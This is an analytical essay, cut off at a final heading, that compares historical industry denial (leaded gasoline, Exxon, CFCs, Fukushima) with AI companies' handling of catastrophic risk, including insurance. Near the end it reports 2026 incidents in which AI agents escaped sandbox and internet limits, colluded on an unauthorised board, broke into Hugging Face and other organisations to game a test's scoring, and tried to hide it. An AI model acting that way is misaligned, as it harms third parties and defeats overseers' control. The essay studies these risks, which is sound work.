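Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom GM had hired the year before, made the argument that settled the conference. He promised that the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline at once if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. Until then, he said, nobody should discard so useful a product on the basis of opinion (reprinted in Nriagu, 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*). Historians call this the Kehoe rule, under which people who fear harm must prove it before anyone has to act.

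Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, wanted the opposite rule, that nobody should sell such a substance until someone had proved it harmless. Kehoe's rule put more of the risk on the public than on Ethyl, though it sounds like ordinary scientific caution. Ethyl lost nothing by it if leaded gasoline was safe. If the gasoline was dangerous, proving it would take many years, and the company would profit in the meantime while the public breathed the lead.

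The Surgeon General then appointed seven eminent scientists, who had about seven months to investigate. They examined 252 men in Ohio, of whom 134 drove or serviced vehicles running on leaded gasoline, and found "no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline". A study of this size could rule out only a common illness. Even if leaded gasoline made 2.2% of exposed people ill, a sample of 134 would contain no cases about one time in twenty (0.978^134 ≈ 0.05). In a country of 115 million people, 2.2% is 2.5 million. The study also included no children, who turned out to be most at risk.

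The committee warned that longer use might bring on chronic diseases "of a less obvious character" and asked Congress to pay for continued research. Kehoe advised that industry should pay instead, and the Public Health Service took his advice. The lead industry built him a laboratory and paid all of his salary except a dollar a year, which came from the University of Cincinnati. In 1966 he told a Senate hearing that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population. Sales of leaded gasoline had resumed in 1926, and by the early 1970s American drivers were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

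Kehoe may well have believed in his results. He measured lead in ordinary people, found some in everyone, saw that most of them seemed well, and concluded that a certain amount was natural. But he had nobody uncontaminated to compare them with. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist with no stake in the lead industry, used rocks, seawater and other natural sources to estimate how much lead people would carry without industrial pollution. He concluded that Americans carried at least 100 times as much. City air held about 2,000 times the natural amount.

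Patterson told the senators that someone who wanted to sell lead additives would read the data differently from someone who wanted to protect public health. Kehoe's career may be the best example of motivated discounting in the three histories, but nobody has found a letter that would settle whether his industry pay shaped his judgment. Other researchers shared some of his assumptions without being paid by the industry.

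In 1979 Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, measured lead in children's shed milk teeth and found that children with the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least. By then the government had dropped the Kehoe rule. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed limits in 1972, it argued that the Clean Air Act let it act without irrefutable evidence of harm. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes how hard it was to find scientists willing to support this position publicly.

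Industry's interests had changed as well. GM and Standard Oil had sold Ethyl in 1962. Around 1970 carmakers began to plan catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but are ruined by lead, and GM's president called for lead to be removed from gasoline. GM could accept the change because it no longer needed the additive, and it didn't say it had been wrong about the health effects. As sales of leaded gasoline fell, Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980.

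In 1985 the EPA estimated that removing about 90% of the remaining lead in leaded gasoline would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986, or roughly half a cent per gallon of gasoline sold in the US. It estimated that year's benefits at $1.9 billion, or $7.8 billion if lead raised adults' blood pressure, as new research suggested. The EPA went ahead with the reduction, but other countries took longer, and Algeria, the last to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021.

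### Fossil fuels

By the late 1970s Exxon, then the world's largest oil company, had its own climate scientists. An internal study in 1979 reported that, according to the most widely held theory, burning fossil fuels would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". An internal briefing in 1982 estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.3–3.1 °C, but added that nobody could yet detect any warming.

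Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared papers like these with what the company told the public. They collected 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, which the two companies formed by merging in 1999. These included 36 advertisements in The New York Times written in the style of opinion articles. They sorted each document by whether it accepted that climate change is real and caused by humans. Since some doubt was reasonable at first, they didn't count doubts expressed up to 1990 about warming or up to 1995 about its human cause, the years when the UN's panel of climate scientists reached each conclusion.

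| Documents that took a position | Accepted human-caused climate change | Expressed unreasonable doubt only |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers (47) | 83% | 2% |
| Internal documents (20) | 80% | almost none |
| Advertisements (26) | 12% | 81% |

The remaining documents mixed the two or expressed only reasonable doubt. In 1997, when governments were negotiating the Kyoto climate treaty, nine of the advertisements cast doubt on the science. In one, Mobil wrote that the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". Two years earlier, Mobil had helped write an industry primer that rejected the sceptics' arguments as unconvincing. In 2000, ExxonMobil used a graph of sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea to suggest that recent warming was natural. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had collected the data, called this very misleading, because one patch of the Atlantic can't represent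 the whole planet.

The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt, because nearly all of the documents date from before 1990. Without that allowance, only 17% accept climate change outright, 61% combine acceptance with doubt and 22% express only doubt. The private and public statements still differ, since the advertisements presented only the doubts from a mixed discussion, and did so after the evidence had become stronger.

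*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the temperature forecasts that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures later observed. Depending on the scoring method, 63–83% of the forecasts were accurate. On average they predicted 0.2 °C of warming per decade, and they were about as accurate as independent scientists' forecasts at the time.

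ExxonMobil has rejected all of this. It argues that its scientists published their work openly, in more than 50 peer-reviewed papers, and that a company trying to hide research would hardly do that. Supran and Oreskes accept that point and say their complaint is about what the company told people who don't read scientific journals. Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, objected that they had examined less than 3% of the available advertisements. He also said they had conflated two separate companies, so that one company's advertisements looked dishonest because of what the other knew privately.

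Supran and Oreskes answered in their *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) that most of the advertisements had nothing to do with climate, and that a wider search of 1,448 of them strengthened the result. They also cited a 1983 Mobil report, written well before the company's advertising campaign, which estimated warming of 1.7–3.3 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide and cautioned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. They added that Swarup relied on a critical review without mentioning that ExxonMobil had hired its author. Their own study received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which had publicly condemned ExxonMobil, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

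In 2019 a New York court cleared ExxonMobil of misleading its investors about the cost of future climate rules. The judge said the case was about securities law, not the company's responsibility for climate change.

Accurate forecasts by a company's scientists don't prove that its executives believed them. In October 1997 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than twenty years earlier. His own researchers would have disagreed, but he may have believed it. In large companies, different people do the research and make the public statements. If the scientists are candid, but the executives avoid or discount their reports and the advertising department writes what the executives want, the company misleads the public, perhaps without any of its staff knowingly lying. Bénabou's finding that denial spreads more easily down a hierarchy than up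 would predict something like this.

### How the conduct sorts

| | Concealment | Motivated discounting | Open trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Strong evidence for the companies, from the 1953 and 1958 reports and the later memos | Possible for individual executives, but few documents bear on it | Not by the companies. British ministers admitted the link but weighed the revenue in private |
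| Leaded gasoline | Good evidence, from the veto over the Bureau of Mines, the unreported illnesses and Hayhurst's letter | Plausible for Midgley in 1922 and for Kehoe throughout | For workers' deaths only |
| Fossil fuels | Good evidence for the companies, weaker for any one executive | Plausible for executives such as Raymond | Common among governments, such as Norway's |

Norway accepts climate science and has taxed carbon emissions since 1991, but it still sells oil and gas. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. Some senators doubted the science, but those who accepted it could vote the same way.

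The table has more examples of concealment (left) than of self-deception (middle). Concealment may have been more common, but it is also what lawyers look for. American courts can make a company accused of fraud hand over its papers, and proving fraud requires showing that the company knew its claims were false. A manager who has sincerely talked himself into a low estimate of the risk never writes a memo saying he has done so. The archives would probably look much the same even if self-deception had been several times as common as lying.

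### Dependence or campaign

Society's dependence doesn't explain the long delay in removing lead from gasoline, because the lead was easy to give up. Removing most of it cost half a cent a gallon, even after refiners and carmakers had spent sixty years building around it. The country depended on gasoline, but only Ethyl and its owners depended on the lead. *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005) finds that industry executives falsely claimed there was no alternative, when other additives, including alcohol, could also stop the knocking. Fifty years passed before any challenge had an effect.

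The belief that the country depended on lead still mattered. Rosner and Markowitz blame the delay less on corrupt scientists than on honest ones, who agreed to a quick study because the economy was growing up around the car and nobody wanted to disrupt it. They infer this motive from how the scientists behaved, since few besides Hayhurst put it in writing. But it is the kind of influence we would expect if the argument about AI is right. The officials took the industry's word on both the danger of lead and the cost of giving it up, though they could have checked the cost more easily.

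The world does depend heavily on fossil fuels, which still supply about 80% of its energy. Advertisements in American newspapers can't explain why emissions also rose in China, or why annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990, when the UN's climate panel published its first report. Many governments accepted the science but found the remedy too expensive. Falling prices have probably done more to change their policies than further evidence has, since countries began building solar power in bulk once it became cheap.

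Economic dependence on tobacco fell between dependence on leaded gasoline and dependence on fossil fuels. Governments liked the revenue, smokers were addicted, and some farming regions depended on the crop, but no economy would have stopped without cigarettes. In the United States, where tobacco supplied a much smaller share of the government's income than in Britain, the industry's campaign seems more likely than economic dependence to have caused most of the delay.

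In all three industries the people with most to lose were few, rich and easy to organise. The European Environment Agency notes that sponsoring, publishing and criticising research is expensive, so companies can coordinate this work while public health groups tend to act separately. Premise 3 (that actors with a large stake lower their estimates, or speak as if they had) therefore fits the producers well, mostly in the second sense. It mostly doesn't fit governments and the wider public, who often accepted that the product they depended on was dangerous but put off acting.

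### A harm that builds up and a harm that strikes once

Smoking, lead and carbon dioxide do damage a little at a time to very many people, which made the damage measurable. Among British men over 45, lung cancer became six times as common between 1930 and 1945. Researchers could count cancers, test blood and read thermometers. The companies could slow the science down, but evidence kept accumulating with every year of delay.

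An AI catastrophe might provide no such data. Suppose a technology is either safe or has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and someone initially thinks the two are equally likely. If the technology is dangerous, it has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of going 20 years without a disaster. After 20 such years, the person should therefore put the chance that it is dangerous at 0.82/(1 + 0.82), or 45%, down from 50%.

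Kehoe's rule of requiring proof of harm before acting would be far worse for AI than it was for lead. Lead damaged children for decades before the harm was proven and a ban followed, but the proof of this kind of AI risk would be the catastrophe itself, and nobody would be left to act on it.

Slow harms can draw a weaker response than sudden ones, though. Henderson foresaw in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government recognized the danger. The five sudden deaths in New Jersey led to bans within weeks, but the gradual poisoning of the whole population led to almost no action for half a century. If AI systems cause smaller accidents first, people may respond to those much faster than they did to lead in the air, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an accident that everyone could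 see. The history of the older industries doesn't show whether small AI accidents will come first, or whether they will resemble a catastrophic one.

The people at risk differ too. Nriagu points out that a cigarette mainly endangers the person who chose to smoke it, while exhaust fumes reach whole communities. A tobacco executive who privately accepted the evidence could give up smoking and keep his job. The head of an AI company could not protect himself in a similar way from a catastrophe that kills most people. This gives him a reason to want an accurate estimate of the risk but also, if Bénabou is right about dread, a reason to avoid finding out.

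Kayser-Bril adds that AI companies have advertised the danger of their product, whereas cigarette makers and the nuclear industry minimised theirs. He thinks AI companies do this to distract from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to persuade politicians that only the makers can control the systems. His evidence is mostly timing, since European leaders began to repeat the companies' warnings of extinction in 2023 and weakened parts of the EU's AI law some months later. He offers no document like those from the tobacco archives, and allows that the executives probably just noticed that the message worked. Whatever the motive, warning the public of extinction departs from the Plaza Hotel plan.

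### Choosing cases by how they ended

People cite tobacco, lead and oil because they went badly, so these cases are a poor guide to how often large stakes lead to denial. In a hypothetical group of 50 industries that each received a correct early warning about a product, 40 fixed the problem within a few years and 10 denied it for decades. If historians write books only about those 10, a reader who knows only the books will conclude that industries with a lot to lose always deny the danger, when only one in five did.

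Comparisons with these industries also leave out companies that played down a danger that turned out not to exist. When people feared that mobile phones caused brain tumours, the manufacturers played down the danger, and brain cancer rates have stayed roughly flat while nearly everyone acquired a phone. At the time, a company dismissing a false alarm behaves just like one dismissing a real danger, so anyone in 1954 who had only the tobacco industry's Frank Statement to go on couldn't have told whether the danger was real.

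Some bias runs the other way, because a company that concealed a harm so well that nobody ever found it is missing from both the famous cases and the successes. Records are also much better in the United States, where lawsuits force companies to open their files, than in countries where state-owned firms made the same products. A fair count would start from a list of warnings drawn up without regard to how they turned out, and would include industries whose caution worked, such as commercial aviation, along with failures like the Fukushima nuclear accident. The three histories show that an industry can mislead the public about a deadly product for decades, but without such a count they give no rate that anyone could apply to AI.

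## The argument that larger stakes bring more scrutiny

Supporters of the scrutiny view can point to industries with better records than tobacco, lead and oil. Commercial flying, for example, became about forty times safer over the half century in which the world came to depend on it. The strongest version of the view relies on scrutiny from outsiders, because as a technology spreads, its makers become a small minority of the people it could harm.

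### How reliance can increase scrutiny

A product's dangers are easier to see when it has more users. If a fault injures one user in 100,000 each year, a product with 10,000 users causes about one injury a decade, which looks like bad luck. With 10 million users, it injures 100 people a year, and a doctor or statistician can spot the pattern.

More users also make it more profitable to sue. Suppose it costs a law firm $5 million to investigate a fault that has cost each user $300 on average. The firm would keep a third of any damages and has an even chance of winning, so it can expect to earn $50 per user. It would lose money on a product with 10,000 users and break even at 100,000. With 10 million users it could expect $500 million, and many firms would compete to find the fault. The total number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according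 to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Insurers lose money if they price a danger too low. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and most states and cities have since written its model safety codes into law. Withdrawing insurance can also stop an activity. In 2012 the United States and Europe kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their insurance.

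Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks, and investors can sue over omissions. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that its models had been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions", according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Companies in rival industries that sell a safer alternative win customers by publicising the danger. Journalists reach a larger audience, and politicians gain more votes, by drawing attention to a fault in something everyone uses.

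The main strength of the scrutiny view is that it doesn't require anyone to be public-spirited. If it is right, then as reliance on AI deepens (premise 1), the claim that the correcting forces are too weak (premise 4) becomes less true.

### Commercial aviation

Between 1968 and 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight. In 2018–2022 the figure was one in 13.7 million, as MIT News' *Study* reported. Arnold Barnett, who co-wrote the research, counts deaths per boarding because that gives the fraction of passengers who died on their journeys. Airlines carried roughly 4 billion passengers a year, according to Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020). At the earlier death rate, about 11,000 of them would have died each year, compared with about 300 at the recent rate.

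In aviation, it helps that a crash is sudden and public, that passengers can switch airlines the next day, and that the pilots are on board. The investigators also have little reason to protect anyone. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates airline crashes and publishes the causes. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the mid-1970s because its findings often criticised that department's regulators. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, so people can learn from those as well as from crashes.

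Growing dependence may not have caused the improvement in air safety. Better engines and navigation would have saved lives anyway, and some people fly more because flying is safer. The Boeing 737 MAX also shows that scrutiny can fail when the stakes are high. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety assessment. Although the United States had the most at stake in Boeing, it grounded the aircraft only after most other countries had. Still, the aircraft stayed on the ground there for twenty months, and the industry survived to learn from the mistake. Barnett himself sees no guarantee of further progress, and newmobility.news' *MIT* (2024) mentions recent near collisions on American runways.

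### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in aerosol cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, one of the companies behind leaded gasoline, had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont asked for a delay of two or three years while scientists studied the question, and warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans. DuPont also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, much as Kehoe had promised for leaded gasoline.

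Companies that bought CFCs acted before governments did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and federal agencies then proposed to end nonessential aerosol uses.

Scrutiny of CFCs faded in the early 1980s. The National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%, from the 10–15% that scientists had expected, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. So scientists with no stake in CFCs had underestimated the danger too.

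In 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tried. That September DuPont publicly supported international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production by 2000. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The protocol, which governments later tightened, has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

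A DuPont executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had made the important decision in 1986. CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them. But customers wouldn't pay that much while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to restrict its own product. In a 1986 position statement, DuPont wrote that alternatives could be available in volume in roughly five years if the incentives existed. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) dates the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents to the 1940s, contrary to the suggestion that the company wanted a ban because they were expiring.

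The availability of substitutes explains why DuPont could accept limits, but not why limits became likely. The company had known of several substitutes since the late 1970s but had set them aside as too toxic or too expensive. It changed its position after the ozone hole alarmed the public and strict American rules looked inevitable. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) adds that ozone depletion was unusually well suited to a technological solution, and that companies controlled the technology.

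DuPont's stake in CFCs (*S*) shrank while the evidence against them (*E*) grew, so its change of position doesn't show which mattered more. The positions it took next are more telling, because they suited what it now had to sell. By 1991, after more than a decade of stressing the uncertainties, DuPont was stressing the danger of delay and encouraging the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the CFC ban. But when environmental groups wanted to ban many of the HCFCs, substitutes that also damage ozone, though much less, DuPont replied that industry couldn't do without them.

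The CFC case therefore supports the scrutiny view only modestly. Independent scientists and the public put the industry under heavy pressure, but giving up CFCs cost little. CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator, and the largest producer expected to profit from replacing them.

### Japanese nuclear power

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the electricity that cooled the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which could demand documents. Its 2012 report concluded that the accident was "manmade" and that all its direct causes had been foreseeable.

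Of all the precedents, Japanese nuclear power most resembles what premise 3 predicts for AI, because the feared event was a rare disaster and a whole country depended on the technology. Japan has almost no oil, so after the oil crises of the 1970s it turned to nuclear power for energy security. By 2010 reactors supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. In the commission's account, this national goal made nuclear power "immune to scrutiny by civil society", whereas the scrutiny view implies that it should have brought more scrutiny. The safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

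Japanese critics speak of a "safety myth", the official assurance that a serious accident could not happen. The commission found that regulators and power companies had guaranteed nuclear safety so often that they were reluctant to improve it. A stricter rule might have forced existing reactors to close, or helped the activists who were suing the companies. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), opposed new rules partly because they would have weakened its position in court. Fear of lawsuits, which are supposed to increase scrutiny, gave the company a reason not to fix a problem.

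From 2006, TEPCO and NISA knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power. They also knew that a wave higher than the official engineering estimate could damage the reactor cores, and researchers had repeatedly warned that such waves were quite possible. TEPCO used a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was too improbable to prepare for, but also argued that probability calculations were too uncertain to base safety decisions on. NISA told the power companies that they needn't plan for a total loss of power because it was unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification. TEPCO also moved its deadline for earthquake safety checks from June 2009 to January 2016 without asking anyone. The risks that its managers discussed at headquarters included a loss of public trust and lower use of the reactors, but not a severe accident.

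Accepting a method when its results are reassuring and rejecting it when they aren't is typical of motivated discounting. NISA also concealed its tsunami evaluations, telling the public nothing about them and keeping no records. The commission had the advantage of hindsight, though. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, ruling that the evidence they had did not oblige them to shut the plant.

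The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed features of Japanese culture such as "reflexive obedience". But the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre, shut down safely because another Japanese company had built it on higher ground. That company had the same culture, the same regulator and a similar stake in nuclear power. Neither culture nor dependence made the disaster inevitable, though dependence probably helped TEPCO get away with its delays.

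### What separates the outcomes

Six conditions might explain why scrutiny worked better in some industries than in others.

| Condition | Aviation | CFCs | Japanese nuclear power before 2011 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm visible early | Yes | Yes, once scientists found the ozone hole | Little, because companies hid small accidents | Yes for small incidents, perhaps not for a catastrophe |
| Short delay between cause and harm | Usually | No, decades | No, forty years of apparent safety | Short for a break-in, unknown for a loss of control |
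| Clear cause | Usually | Disputed until 1987 | Yes, but only afterwards | Often unclear |
| Survivable first accidents | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the country | Not guaranteed |
| A substitute | Few for long journeys | Yes, and profitable | Yes, imported fuel at a high cost | For some uses |
| An investigator who doesn't depend on the product | Yes | Yes, university and government scientists | No | Few |

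Three cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, but they rule out some simple answers. Aviation improved without a good substitute, and governments dealt with CFCs despite a delay of decades. Both successes had an independent investigator and early visibility, while Japan had neither. These two conditions are connected, since Japanese companies could cover up small accidents partly because no outsider had the power to look for them.

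AI causes plenty of visible harm. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 2024. People learned of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face partly because the victim was a separate company that could announce it. If a system broke the rules only inside its developer's network, outsiders would probably have to rely on the developer to tell them.

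The causes of AI incidents are harder to establish than those of plane crashes, where investigators usually recover a flight recorder. Fakti.bg's *Insurers argue over who will bear the risk of artificial intelligence* quotes Daniel Roth, who handles cyber claims for the insurer Axa XL, telling a conference in Philadelphia that after a break-in "we may not even know whether AI was used". If AI weakens people's control gradually, there may be no single event to investigate.

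Small accidents usually come first if they are much more common than large ones. If an AI failure is 20 times as likely to be small as catastrophic, the chance that the first one is small is 20 in 21, or about 95%, so people would very probably get a warning. But the warning helps only if fixing the cause of small failures also prevents large ones. Some AI safety researchers fear a system that behaves well until it is capable enough to defy its operators successfully. Such a system would give no small warnings. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, says that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal what they were doing but failed.

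Many firms could fall back on older AI systems or on their staff, but a developer has nothing else to sell. The CFC case suggests this could change if a developer found a safer kind of AI that its rivals couldn't easily copy. The developer would then profit from a ban on the riskier kind, as DuPont did.

AI also lacks a well-established independent investigator. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system. The database would be cheap, but near-miss reports are only useful if the people who receive them don't depend on the product. Such people will become harder to find as more experts work for AI companies and more pensions depend on AI shares.

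### Whether scrutiny comes only after a disaster

Critics of the scrutiny argument say that people look closely only after a disaster, and much of the history supports them. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. In Japan, lawmakers revised nuclear rules piecemeal after accidents, and the industry learned little from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl because those disasters had happened elsewhere. After Fukushima, Japan replaced its regulator and by May 2012 had shut down all its reactors. Replacing nuclear power with imported fuel was very expensive, but the country kept running.

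The regulation of CFCs is the best answer to the critics. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly linked the ozone hole to CFCs, and well before anyone could count additional cases of skin cancer. They acted on a forecast and one alarming observation. So scrutiny can come before a disaster, at least when there is a visible sign of danger and the remedy is affordable.

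Nuclear power in the United States shows that scrutiny can come early and still not stop an industry. In the 1950s, before any commercial reactor had had a serious accident, private insurers refused to cover commercial reactors at any price that electricity companies could pay. Insurers were the outsiders with the most money at risk. The government wanted nuclear power, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which committed the government to help cover the largest losses and limited what the industry would have to pay. This may have been a reasonable trade-off, made openly, but it also removed much of the insurers' influence over safety.

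### What insurers have done about AI

Insurers began to exclude AI from their policies before it had caused any catastrophe. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the American insurer W. R. Berkley wanted to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In January 2026 a subsidiary of Verisk, which writes the standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced an optional clause excluding generative AI. The clause is for general liability policies, the standard cover against claims by outsiders. By April state officials had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to a press report that CSIS cites. By the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions in 49 states, according to a count mentioned by Bloomberg Law. In July a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes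 Omnipresent* (2026) said that insurers were "moving very quickly to limit this exposure".

Insurers have retreated less than the count suggests, because filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option of using it. The insurer AIG told The Wall Street Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, carried by Hindustan Times). Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to go elsewhere. Insurers have also not widely excluded AI from cyber policies, so Stewarts thinks a company attacked the way Hugging Face was could probably still claim. It is much less clear whether the company that built the attacking system is covered.

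AI developers can buy very little insurance compared with what they might have to pay. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover in October 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the specialist insurer Testudo, said that the biggest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

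Insurers rely on their clients' losses being mostly unrelated. A thousand houses rarely burn down on the same night, but a fault in one popular AI model could harm thousands of clients at once. Insurers also can't easily see how a client uses AI, so they can't tell careful clients from careless ones.

Insurers' retreat from covering AI is evidence that they, who lose money if they underestimate its risks, are not reassured. But a blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike, so it gives neither a reason to improve. CSIS calls this regulating "by withdrawal". The small specialist market gives companies more reason to improve. Its insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely a system is to make errors, and Beazley asks how a company governs its AI before agreeing to cover it.

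Insurers have a stake in AI too. The broker Aon has called AI data centres "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity". Insurance can also discourage candour, as lawsuits did at TEPCO. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances use a company's internal report of a safety problem to refuse cover to its executives. He thought this would pressure companies to honour a voluntary safety agreement, but it could also make executives reluctant to put their worries in writing.

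Even well-informed insurers would focus on the losses they might have to pay. Suppose a developer has a $50 million policy. Each year there is a 5% chance of a data leak costing $40 million, and a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion.

| | Average yearly cost to the insurer | Average yearly cost to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 5% × $40 million = $2 million | $2 million |
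| Disaster | 0.1% × $50 million = $50,000 | 0.1% × $10 trillion = $10 billion |

Halving the risk of a leak would save the insurer $1 million a year, while eliminating the risk of disaster would save it only $50,000. It would therefore offer a discount up to 20 times as large for reducing the risk of a leak, although the disaster costs the world 5,000 times as much on average. More insurance of this kind would bring more scrutiny of AI, but almost none of catastrophic risk. Lawsuits have the same weakness, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Voters can worry about the wrong danger too. Many who opposed data centres in November 2026 may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

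Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants governments to require AI developers to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Insurers would then have to inspect the developers before covering them. But if governments also covered the largest losses, as they do for nuclear power, insurers would still have little money at stake in the worst outcomes.

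## What AI companies say and do about the dangers

Insurers, regulators and investors depend partly on what AI developers tell them about their own systems. The developers have been far more open about the danger than the tobacco companies were. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both companies have since grown enormously and continued to develop AI, so their conduct is a better guide than their warnings to how seriously they take the danger.

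### The break-in at Hugging Face and the pauses

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 11–13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

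Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic then wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, according to a list of complaints reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The misconfiguration can explain how a model reached a real company's network, and perhaps why it mistook that company for part of the test, but it doesn't show whether the model would have stopped if it had known. Of the two companies' statements in 2026, this letter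 came closest to the older industries' habit of offering Congress the most comfortable explanation available.

The companies also stopped some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. In September another agent got around the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

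These pauses cost money, and the tobacco companies did nothing similar. But the Ethyl Corporation stopped selling its lead additive for about a year after the deaths in New Jersey, and then sold it for another half-century. Each pause in 2026 also followed an accident or a failed test, so the pauses show that the companies respond to problems they can see. They are much weaker evidence of how the companies would treat a danger that had not caused an incident.

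### Warnings from inside

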